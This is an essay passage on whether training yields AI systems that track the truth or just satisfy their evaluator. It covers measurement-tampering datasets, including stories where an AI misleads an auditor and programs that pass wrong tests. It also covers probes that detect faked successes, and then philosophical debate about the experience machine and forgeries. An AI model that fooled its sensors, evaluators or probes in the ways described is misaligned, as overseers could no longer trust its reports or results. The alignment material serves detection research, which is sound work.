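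1. Define one utility that rewards the best guess about the truth and another that rewards matching the evaluator.
2. In training the evaluator is always right, so the two utilities have the same optimal policies.
3. Take a system that is optimal for matching the evaluator everywhere. In training, it is also optimal for telling the truth.
4. Outside training, where the evaluator errs, this system repeats the errors.
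5. The strategy may output any system that is optimal in training, so it may output this one.

If we remove the 100 programs whose bugs the engineer misses from the invented example, both systems score 900 out of 900. When somebody later submits code with such a bug, the honest system answers "incorrect" and the simulator answers "correct".

### "Possible" doesn't mean "likely"

The paper's title suggests more than the theorems prove. Theorem 5.2 is compatible with training producing an honest system, and it doesn't give the probability of a simulator. The theorem would still be true if training produced an honest system 999,999 times in a million.

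The argument depends mostly on the word "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The theorem shows that the simulator is optimal in training. Once we assume that a strategy may output any system that is optimal in training, the rest of the argument follows fairly quickly.

Real training methods may well favour one system over another with the same score. As a toy example, suppose that a network already contains two features. The first is +10 when a diamond is present and −10 when it isn't. The second is +1 when every instrument reads "diamond" and −1 when they don't. In training the two always have the same sign. A simple classifier adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight. If the weights start at zero, ordinary gradient descent changes each one in proportion to the size of its feature, so they end up in the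 ratio 10 to 1. Up to a constant factor, the classifier then gives

real diamond: 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101

perfect fake: 10 × (−10) + 1 × 1 = −99

The classifier rejects the fake, though it has never seen one. If we swap the sizes of the features, the fake scores +99 and the classifier accepts it. The feedback is the same in both cases and depends only on the classifier's answers. The outcome depends on how strongly the network happened to represent each feature beforehand.

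Perfect scores alone can't guarantee that a system aims at the thing itself. Developers might get that guarantee, or at least good odds, by learning more about how training selects among systems with equal scores. Friedl and colleagues hope for methods that use a system's internal workings to give feedback.

The paper's other assumptions mostly make honesty easier. The system and its developers share the same set of variables, so a question about "the diamond" can't refer to something else in the system's model. The evaluator has a correct model of the world, an assumption the paper calls optimistic. Theorem 5.1 also requires that the system's answer affect nothing except its reward. This condition is more realistic for a weather reporter than for the machinery in the vault, which can move the diamond.

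### Four datasets of real and fake successes

Whether a system is likely to learn the right target is partly an empirical question, which Roger and colleagues had begun to study three years earlier. The code vault described at the start was one of four datasets they built. In each, several measurements normally reveal whether a claim is true, but sometimes all of them are positive when the claim is false.

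| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Fake success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is a diamond in the vault? | Shine, hardness, printed description | The diamond is gone, but all three readings are positive |
| Generated stories | Will the AI in the story reach its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transactions | The AI misleads the auditor |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | Other conditions produce the same features |
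| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | 5 to 10 test cases | A wrong program passes every test |

In one example from the last dataset, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead. It passes if the tests are 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, but it would fail a test of 1 + 2 = 3.

The datasets are artificial. For the stories, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote the text, predicted what the auditor would find, and supplied the "true" answer. The vault programs came from 105 hand-written templates, 29 of which couldn't produce successful tampering and so supplied the trusted examples.

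Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn it into a detector of fake successes without telling it which successes were fake. They had the true answers but used them mainly to evaluate the detector. Their metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real success gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

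The simplest approach was to train on the trusted examples and hope that the model would generalise to the right concept. Theorem 5.2 describes this situation, in which the feedback is perfect but two targets fit it. On the stories, some detectors trained this way scored well below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rate fake successes above real ones. So models do sometimes generalise to the wrong target in practice, at least in a toy setting.

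### How fakes give themselves away

Better methods relied on two ways in which real and fake successes might differ.

Partial failures may help distinguish a plan to guard a diamond from a plan to fool the two cameras watching it. If the guarding goes wrong, both cameras show an empty pedestal, but if the tampering goes wrong, the cameras may disagree. Failed attempts at tampering may also have something in common with successful ones.

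Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a larger network, to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagreed. They then applied it to examples in which every measurement was positive. It scored 0.93 on the vault data. A second probe, trained to distinguish trusted successes from all untrusted ones in the hope that fakes would look stranger, scored 0.91.

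The second difference is why the measurements agree. In a real success, they agree because of the diamond, as in the trusted examples, while in a fake something else has to make them agree. Exclusion fine-tuning, a method designed to exploit this difference, scored 0.89 on the vault. But a version without the step that was supposed to make it work scored 0.90, so the explanation for its success is probably wrong.

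Results on the other datasets were worse:

| Dataset | Score for predicting single measurements | Success at detecting fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | Better than the simple methods, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | 0.84 | Better than the simple methods, but well short of the ceiling |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | No method clearly beat the simple ones |

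The ceiling is the score of a detector trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues describe their results on the vault data as close to this ceiling in one place and not close in another.

Tampering that only partly succeeds leaves no distinctive evidence in the last two datasets, which may be why the methods did poorly there. An honest programmer's mistake often passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement between tests doesn't indicate cheating. The last dataset was also hard because the model couldn't predict the test results very well.

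A score of 0.93 still allows many errors. At the cut-off Roger and colleagues chose, the first probe let through 3.8% of the fakes. If the ratings of real and fake successes followed bell curves of equal width, the same cut-off would reject nearly four in ten real diamonds. That might still be acceptable during training. If fakes made up a fifth of the apparent successes, as they did in the vault's training data, they would make up only about 1.5% of those that passed the probe.

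It's also unclear what the probes had learned. When the researchers replaced the keywords and symbols of the programming language with random letters, the scores barely changed. The models were probably relying mostly on patterns in the data and little on what they had already learned about code. But the probes did about as well on kinds of action that weren't in their training data.

A method that looks for near-misses may fail altogether when an outside thief tries to fool the cameras. Whether the vault's AI stops him or he succeeds, a slightly different outcome would have left the cameras in disagreement, so the method may not be able to tell a foiled theft from a successful one.

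### Later attempts

Later work has made the problem clearer and added some methods, but the results don't amount to a solution.

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) consider cases where a shortcut fits all the training data, and call the right generalisation "fundamentally underspecified". Their method trains several classifiers that agree on the training data but disagree on some of the new, unlabelled examples. In the vault, one classifier might detect diamonds and another might detect unanimous readings. The paper reports competitive results on the 2023 tampering benchmark without using the measurements from the untrusted examples. This is a sensible way to find both candidates, but somebody still has to choose between them, using a few reliable labels or other knowledge of what diamonds are like.

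*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) addresses a related problem outside AI training. It distinguishes errors in recording a value from changes in the process that produces it, and treats them as different interventions on a causal diagram. For example, if the thermometer in a cold store reads 15 °C, the ice stays frozen if the thermometer is faulty but melts if the cooling has failed. The paper works out when data can reveal how often each kind of anomaly occurs, and offers an algorithm for telling them apart.

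The algorithm needs a causal diagram, which people must either know or learn from data. The vault is also a harder case than the cold store if people record only its instrument readings. They then have nothing like the cold store's ice to check, and a fault in all the instruments at once could look just like a change on the pedestal.

### Reading the model itself

The probes suggest a reply to the whole problem. People could also learn about the diamond from a network's internal state, so that state counts as another channel of evidence. Two systems that give the same answers in training may differ internally, and a strategy that examines the difference could favor one over the other.

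To predict the readings of a camera, a scale and a heat probe under thousands of plans, it's often easier to work out first whether the diamond is still there than to work out each reading separately. A network trained to predict well might learn to do this. Roger and colleagues hoped their predictors would, but they had no simple test to confirm it. A predictor can sometimes forecast the readings without computing where the diamond is, as Wentworth pointed out about the thief who has the real diamond.

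Internal signals can also carry information that a system's answers lack. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers changed the output of 19 language models while the models were still writing it. They then measured surprisal, which is higher when text is less probable under the model's own predictions. Surprisal rose in all 19 models, yet their replies almost never reported any interference. Replies that did mention something odd attributed this to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models did not consistently do better.

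This is a different kind of tampering from the vault's, and a rise in surprisal is weak evidence that someone changed the text, because an ordinary misprint would also cause one. But the rise does mean that asking a model what happened and measuring its internal response can give different results, so it is worth measuring the response as well as asking.

A network trained to predict the instruments also has to represent what they will read. Roger and colleagues expected with certainty to find that representation in their networks, but could only hope to find one of the diamond. A probe trained on trusted examples can learn to detect either, because the two agree on those examples. Looking inside the network therefore doesn't automatically remove the ambiguity, since it can still be unclear which of the two the probe detects.

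A probe also becomes less trustworthy once developers use it to decide rewards. The system could then learn to aim for either "a diamond is there" or "every instrument and the probe indicate a diamond". The 2023 experiments used fixed data and put no system under pressure to satisfy the probe, so they don't show how reliable the probes would be under that pressure. A probe stays more trustworthy if developers keep it out of the reward and use it only to check the finished system, for much the same reason that a held-out sensor does.

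### When "seems good" is as natural as "good"

The wrong target may be as natural a concept as the right one. This is a serious objection to the hope that AI systems will form the natural concepts we want, because people who hold it sometimes assume that the wrong target is contrived and the right one will therefore be easy to pick out. "Looks like a diamond on these four instruments but isn't one" does sound more contrived than "is a diamond". But a screen in front of a camera leaves several physical traces, and each of them reveals the same fact. Under the formal conditions, "somebody is faking this" can therefore be a valid latent variable over its own set of channels, and so can "seems good but is actually bad".

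If a network represents both "diamond" (D) and "fake" (F), it can easily combine them:

| Situation | D | F | D or F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diamond | yes | no | yes |
| Empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| Perfect fake | no | yes | yes |

The last column is the concept of appearing to be a diamond. Trusted examples come only from the first two rows, where D and "D or F" are identical, so no number of them can separate the two concepts. That D is a natural concept doesn't help if training can find "D or F" just as easily.

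The objection also helps with catching fakes. If F is a natural concept inside the network, a detector can look for F instead of learning many unrelated tricks separately. The best probe on the vault data was an attempt to find F. A detector that recognises F can reject the third row even if it has never seen a confirmed fake.

People would still have to find out which internal feature is which. For diamonds this seems manageable, because they could open the vault in a few dozen doubtful cases and compare what they find with each candidate feature. Roger and colleagues deliberately left labelled fakes like these out of their trusted data, because they wanted methods that would work even when the checks themselves could be fooled, or when people couldn't understand the fakes well enough to label them.

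Learning to aim at the thing itself is much harder for a concept such as "good advice". Suppose an AI recommends an economic policy whose effects will take thirty years to appear. For now, the only labels are experts' judgments of how good the policy seems. If the system contains one feature for good policies and another for policies that impress experts, those labels will fit the second better.

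## Does the difference matter if nobody could ever detect it?

Whether a counterfeit is the real thing is a separate question from whether anyone should mind having it. A buyer can accept that a laboratory-grown diamond is a diamond and still want a mined one, while a cook who knows that synthetic vanillin isn't natural may not care, because the cake tastes the same. So someone who denies that an undetectable fake is the real thing still has to explain what its owner has lost.

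### Caring about what the evidence doesn't settle

A woman whose brother disappeared ten years ago may hope that he is living happily somewhere. She will probably never find out. But her hope is about him, and it wouldn't come true if somebody merely convinced her that he was fine.

Wentworth builds a general model of such cases in *The Pointers Problem*. He treats a person as an agent with a causal model of the world, whose variables, X, include things like people, trees and cars. The agent chooses the action A that maximises

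E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here u is the agent's utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, and E is the average over everything the agent is unsure of. The agent observes very few of the variables in X directly and infers the rest, so its values depend mostly on latent variables, which the evidence may not determine. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. So the agent can estimate its utility but may never learn the true figure.

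People spend money on things they may never be able to check. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone pays to have a name engraved on a plaque that a spacecraft will carry out of the solar system. If the engraver leaves the name off, the customer may never know. Suppose, with invented figures, that having the name on the plaque is worth £1,000 to her, and that a careful engraver gets it right 99% of the time and a careless one 60%. The careful engraver is worth up to £390 more to her, though she will never see the plaque. If she only wanted to feel sure, she could hire the careless engraver and pay someone to persuade her that he was careful.

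People can value things they never think about, because an agent only needs to compare its options. If its utility is a sum of separate terms and an action changes only one of them, it can ignore the rest. Wentworth says he values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai, but hardly any of his decisions affect that person in a way he could predict, so he never has to work out how happy the person is.

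The difference starts to cause trouble when somebody else tries to help. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks which are better. The person ranks a world low when mass graves are on the news, but doesn't notice the killings in a world where no reporter found the graves. The AI may conclude that the person wants massacres to stay out of the news.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, describes the problem as a conflict between two facts. The things people care about are variables in their own models of the world, yet people care about the actual state of those things, not their estimates of it. He suggests that a good helper should try to estimate the true state of the things we care about, as we conceive of them, even when our own estimates are wrong. If the helper aimed to agree with our estimates instead, it could succeed by fooling us. A patient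 can reasonably trust a psychiatrist's view of her depression over her own, but she wouldn't want one who aimed to convince her she was cured.

This reply has a limit, because a latent variable in someone's model may not correspond to anything in the world. Some people care about the happiness of ghosts, for example, and if there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what it would take to satisfy them. The owner in the vault case doesn't have this problem, since diamonds exist and she knows roughly what would count as having one.

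The theory of natural latents doesn't guarantee that one mind can find what another cares about, either. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper remarked that people often care about things that typical sensor readings don't come close to determining. The guarantee that concepts translate covers only latents that each channel nearly determines, as a good heat probe nearly determines whether a stone is a diamond. But if one smile in five hides unhappiness, seeing a friend smile leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether she is happy, roughly nine times what the probe leaves about the diamond. So the guarantee is weakest for some of the things most people care about most, such as their friends' happiness.

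### The experience machine

Hedonists about well-being hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it, so the actual state of things doesn't matter to that person's well-being apart from how it feels. The best-known objection comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 described a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, and wouldn't remember plugging in. Nozick thought that most people would refuse to enter the machine for life, and that their refusal showed that something besides experience matters to them.

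The experience machine gives the person inside counterfeits that fool every channel of evidence they have. Arguing that virtual worlds are real doesn't help much here, because the user learned the word "friend" outside the machine. But a hedonist can agree that a simulated friend is a fake and still say that it does the user just as much good. The thought experiment therefore tests whether a fake can be as good for someone as the real thing, separately from whether it is the real thing.

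One hedonist reply, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, is Matthew Silverstein's argument that pleasure shapes all our desires, including our desire for reality. On his view, people refuse the machine because of a habit of mind that has generally brought them pleasure. This reply depends on a large claim about human motivation, and the refusals look like evidence against it. A more modest reply is that people refuse for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. They may worry that the machine will break, feel guilty about leaving their children, or prefer things to stay as they are. Of these reasons, philosophers have studied the last, called status quo bias, the most.

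### What people choose

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a reversed version of the experiment, which he ran with 72 American undergraduates. In the story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education summarised it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and offers to unplug you. De Brigard told some students that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum security jail, and others that they were millionaire artists in Monaco.

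Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, ran a larger set of experiments for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). In one version, students advised a stranger called Boris on whether to live in an experience machine or in reality. He had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had happened there. Afterwards he would forget the choice and believe he was in reality.

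In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers later tested American adults online and reported the results in slides titled *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018).

| Experiment | People asked | Choice | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | 79 students | Nozick's original story | 16% |
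| Weijers, 2013 | About 80 students | Boris, happier in the machine | About 55% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Stay plugged in, or wake in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Stay plugged in, or wake rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 adults | An updated version of Nozick's story | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 adults | The same, but friends and family have entered machines of their own | 68% |
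| Rowland, 2017 | 81 adults | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |

The answers depend a great deal on the wording. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. But the pill changes only how people feel and leaves them in contact with the real world, so it isn't the same choice.

### How much is attachment to the status quo?

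De Brigard argued that people are averse to leaving the life they know, whether it is real or virtual. The prison result is weak evidence for this, because almost anyone would prefer a pleasant illusion to a maximum-security prison. The Monaco result is better evidence, because half the students turned down a real life of luxury, which is hard to explain if people care only about reality and pleasure.

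But attachment to the status quo can't explain everything either. In another version, De Brigard told students only that their real life was nothing like the one they had known, and 59% chose to stay plugged in. If only attachment to a familiar life mattered, that share should have been close to the 84% who chose reality in Weijers's test of Nozick's story. Instead, about 41% gave up everything familiar for a real life they knew nothing about. The comparison is rough, since the students were in different countries and De Brigard's groups were small.

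Weijers's experiments allow a more careful estimate. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, he had argued that status quo bias was the best explanation for people's refusal to plug in. His later study moved from Nozick's story to Boris's in three steps, which together raised support for the machine by about 40 percentage points:

- Removing distractions, such as doubts about how well the machine works, added 16 points.
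- Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12.
- Making the stranger someone who had already spent half his life in a machine added another 12.

Only the last step deals directly with the status quo. An earlier pair of tests, with different students, also gave a difference of about 12 points. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias, so the total effect could be as much as 24 points. In his 2018 slides, Weijers suggested about 25, with question marks on both sides. Even the 12 points may be too high, because students in the last step also learned that nearly all of Boris's best experiences had been in the machine, which is a reason to recommend it regardless of the status quo.

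Some of what looks like bias may also be a sensible wish to keep particular things. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people who refuse to switch are trying to keep their relationships and homes. Weijers tested this in 2018. When participants learned that their friends and family had already entered separate machines, the share who would stay in reality fell from 58% to 32%. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), he concluded that people care more about other people than about reality.

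That result is awkward for a hedonist, though. In both versions, the machine offered enhanced copies of the user's friends and family that the user would never suspect were copies. Someone who stays out while the real friends are available, but goes in once they have gone, seems to want the real friends and not just the experience of them, even though the user could never detect the difference from inside. Some participants may instead have been thinking of how their families would feel, although they were instructed not to.

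### Equal happiness and a free extra

In Nozick's story, people can trade some reality for more pleasure, so someone who plugs into the machine may still think that reality matters. Rowland points out that many people who value both would choose the machine if it were pleasant enough. The most direct test for counterfeits keeps the experiences equal and changes only what lies behind them.

In 1994, the philosopher Shelly Kagan described two versions of a businessman's life. In both, he dies happy, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him. He was right in the first version, but in the second everyone deceived him for their own gain, and he never found out. Both lives felt the same to him, but most people think the first went better for him.

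In Rowland's study, which fits the same pattern, 73 of the 81 participants chose the real life for Boris, who would be equally happy in either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article calls this study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. It also raises the "freebie problem". Suppose a hedonist is 99% sure that reality has no value of its own. Boris loses no happiness by living the real life, and there is a 1% chance that he gains something worth having. So even she should choose the real life for him, and her answer is almost no evidence of how much reality matters.

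Rowland anticipated the complaint about the missing option. Participants had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference which life Boris chose. Most said that reality matters in itself. That is reasonable evidence that they weren't just breaking a tie, but because of the freebie problem, they might still give up reality for a small benefit, so we can't conclude that they value it highly.

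De Brigard still holds his view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds the example of people who find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But these users know that the world is virtual, and many of the people they meet there are real, so they aren't living in the kind of counterfeit at issue.

No survey could settle what is good for people, because a majority might be wrong about it. But the results count against the idea that nobody cares about a difference they can't detect. Many people do care, though fewer than Nozick assumed, and many of them would give up the real thing for enough pleasure.

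The answer may also vary from person to person. Some philosophers hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. On this view, most people would lose something by plugging into an experience machine, because they want a real life. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions whether such theories handle the thought experiment as easily as most philosophers assume. These theories seem to imply that the minority who want to plug in would lose nothing, which many people find hard to accept.

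### Blankets and the Queen's silver

Children show a similar concern for originals. In a 2008 study, the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom used a conjuring trick to convince children aged three to six that a machine could make a perfect copy of any object. Some of the children had brought a blanket or soft toy that they slept with. They were less willing to accept a copy of it than other children were to accept a copy of an ordinary favourite toy.

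In a second experiment, children often valued an object more than its copy if they heard that it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. They showed no such preference when the object was valuable for a different reason, such as being made of silver.

The comparisons help test whether children simply doubted that the machine worked, since that doubt should have made them prefer the original silver as well. Doubt doesn't fully explain the blankets either, but it may have contributed, because a child has much more to lose from a slightly wrong blanket than from a slightly wrong toy car. The royal objects are better evidence, since the children had no history with them and the copies looked the same.

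These experiments show that the preference for an original starts early and applies only to some kinds of object, but they don't show that it is wise. A child might think that the Queen left some invisible trace on her spoon, and an adult who pays more for a dead film star's jacket might think much the same. If the preference depends on a false belief about traces, learning the truth ought to weaken it. But a child may also want a blanket because it was with her in hospital, and that preference depends on a true belief.

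### Learning to see a forgery

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued, without appealing to sentiment, that an invisible difference can matter. In *Languages of Art* (1968), he asks us to imagine Rembrandt's painting *Lucretia* next to an excellent forgery. Laboratory tests show which is which, but we can't tell by looking. He asks whether there is any aesthetic difference between them for us now.

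Goodman thought the difference between an original and a forgery matters even to someone who can't yet see it. If we know that one picture is a forgery, we know there may be a difference we could learn to see. We then have a reason to look at the two pictures differently today, because comparing them is how we would train ourselves to see it. A person who believes that both are by Rembrandt has no reason to search for the difference and may never learn to see it.

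Goodman's best example was Han van Meegeren, a Dutch forger who sold his own paintings as Vermeers in the 1930s and 1940s. One of them, *The Supper at Emmaus*, fooled a leading expert and went to a museum in Rotterdam. Van Meegeren confessed in 1945, while under arrest for selling a supposed Vermeer to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. Goodman remarks that even amateurs can now tell a van Meegeren from a Vermeer. While the fakes hung among the Vermeers, they helped define what a Vermeer looked like. Once experts grouped them separately, their shared oddities became easy to see.

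Critics can reply that an invisible difference isn't an aesthetic one. Alfred Lessing argued in 1965 that van Meegeren's picture was exactly as beautiful after his confession as before it. He thought it lacked originality, which depends on its place in the history of art and not on how it looks. A collector could still care about originality, even if it isn't a kind of beauty.

More importantly, Goodman's argument explains why a difference matters if somebody might learn to see it, so it doesn't apply to one that nobody could ever detect. He answers that we can never know that we have such a case, because we can't tell by looking at two pictures today that no one will ever distinguish them by looking. The buyers of van Meegeren's pictures would have been wrong to think they could, and the first buyers of enriched vanillin would have been wrong to think that no laboratory would ever catch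 it.

He also thought that the importance of an original depends on the kind of art. An exact copy of *Lucretia* is a forgery, but a performance of a symphony is equally genuine whether the orchestra plays from the composer's manuscript or from an accurate copy of the score.

### Does anything meet the condition?

A strict hedonist would say that a difference that could never affect anybody's experience can't matter, because it can't make anybody's life better or worse. The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) illustrates this with a woman who has a wish that can come true only after she dies and that won't affect her children. Fulfilling the wish would change nobody's well-being, so the essay concludes that people don't always want what would do them most good.

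That conclusion allows that people can care about things besides well-being. The woman's wish can be about what happens, rather than what she will believe, even if fulfilling it does nobody any good. People's views on well-being also aren't stable. Weijers mentions that people without philosophical training will confidently say whether an event they never experience can affect their well-being, but often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs.

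Even if we accept the hedonist principle, it rarely covers the counterfeits at issue. It applies only to differences that could never affect anybody's experience, and that condition is much harder to meet than being undetectable.

An undetectable difference can do a lot of harm if its effects could have happened anyway. Suppose a genuine drug cures 70% of patients and a convincing fake leaves them to recover on their own, which 60% do. One patient takes the fake and stays ill. If nobody kept a sample of the pill, no one may ever be able to tell whether she received the fake or was unlucky with the real drug. But the fake lowered her chance of recovery by ten percentage points, and she experiences the illness even if nobody can identify its cause.

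The experience may also belong to somebody else. If a simulated companion feels nothing, there is one fewer happy person in the world than its user thinks, and a hedonist who cares about everyone's happiness has to count that. The same goes for a machine that behaves as if it were in pain, because whether it feels anything is a difference in experience even if nobody could detect it. In the vault case, whether the thief has the diamond affects his life, and it also affects the owner's if she ever tries to sell the stone.

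The remaining cases are a small group about origin. Suppose a jeweller is cleaning an inherited diamond and accidentally mixes it up with another stone that matches it atom for atom. She notices nothing and returns one of them, and no record or trace shows which. Nobody's experience will ever depend on whether she returned the right one. Here the hedonist principle does apply, and the most the owner could say is that she would rather have her grandmother's stone. That preference doesn't seem irrational, but she can't act on it now. It could only have made a difference earlier, by leading her to choose a more careful jeweller.
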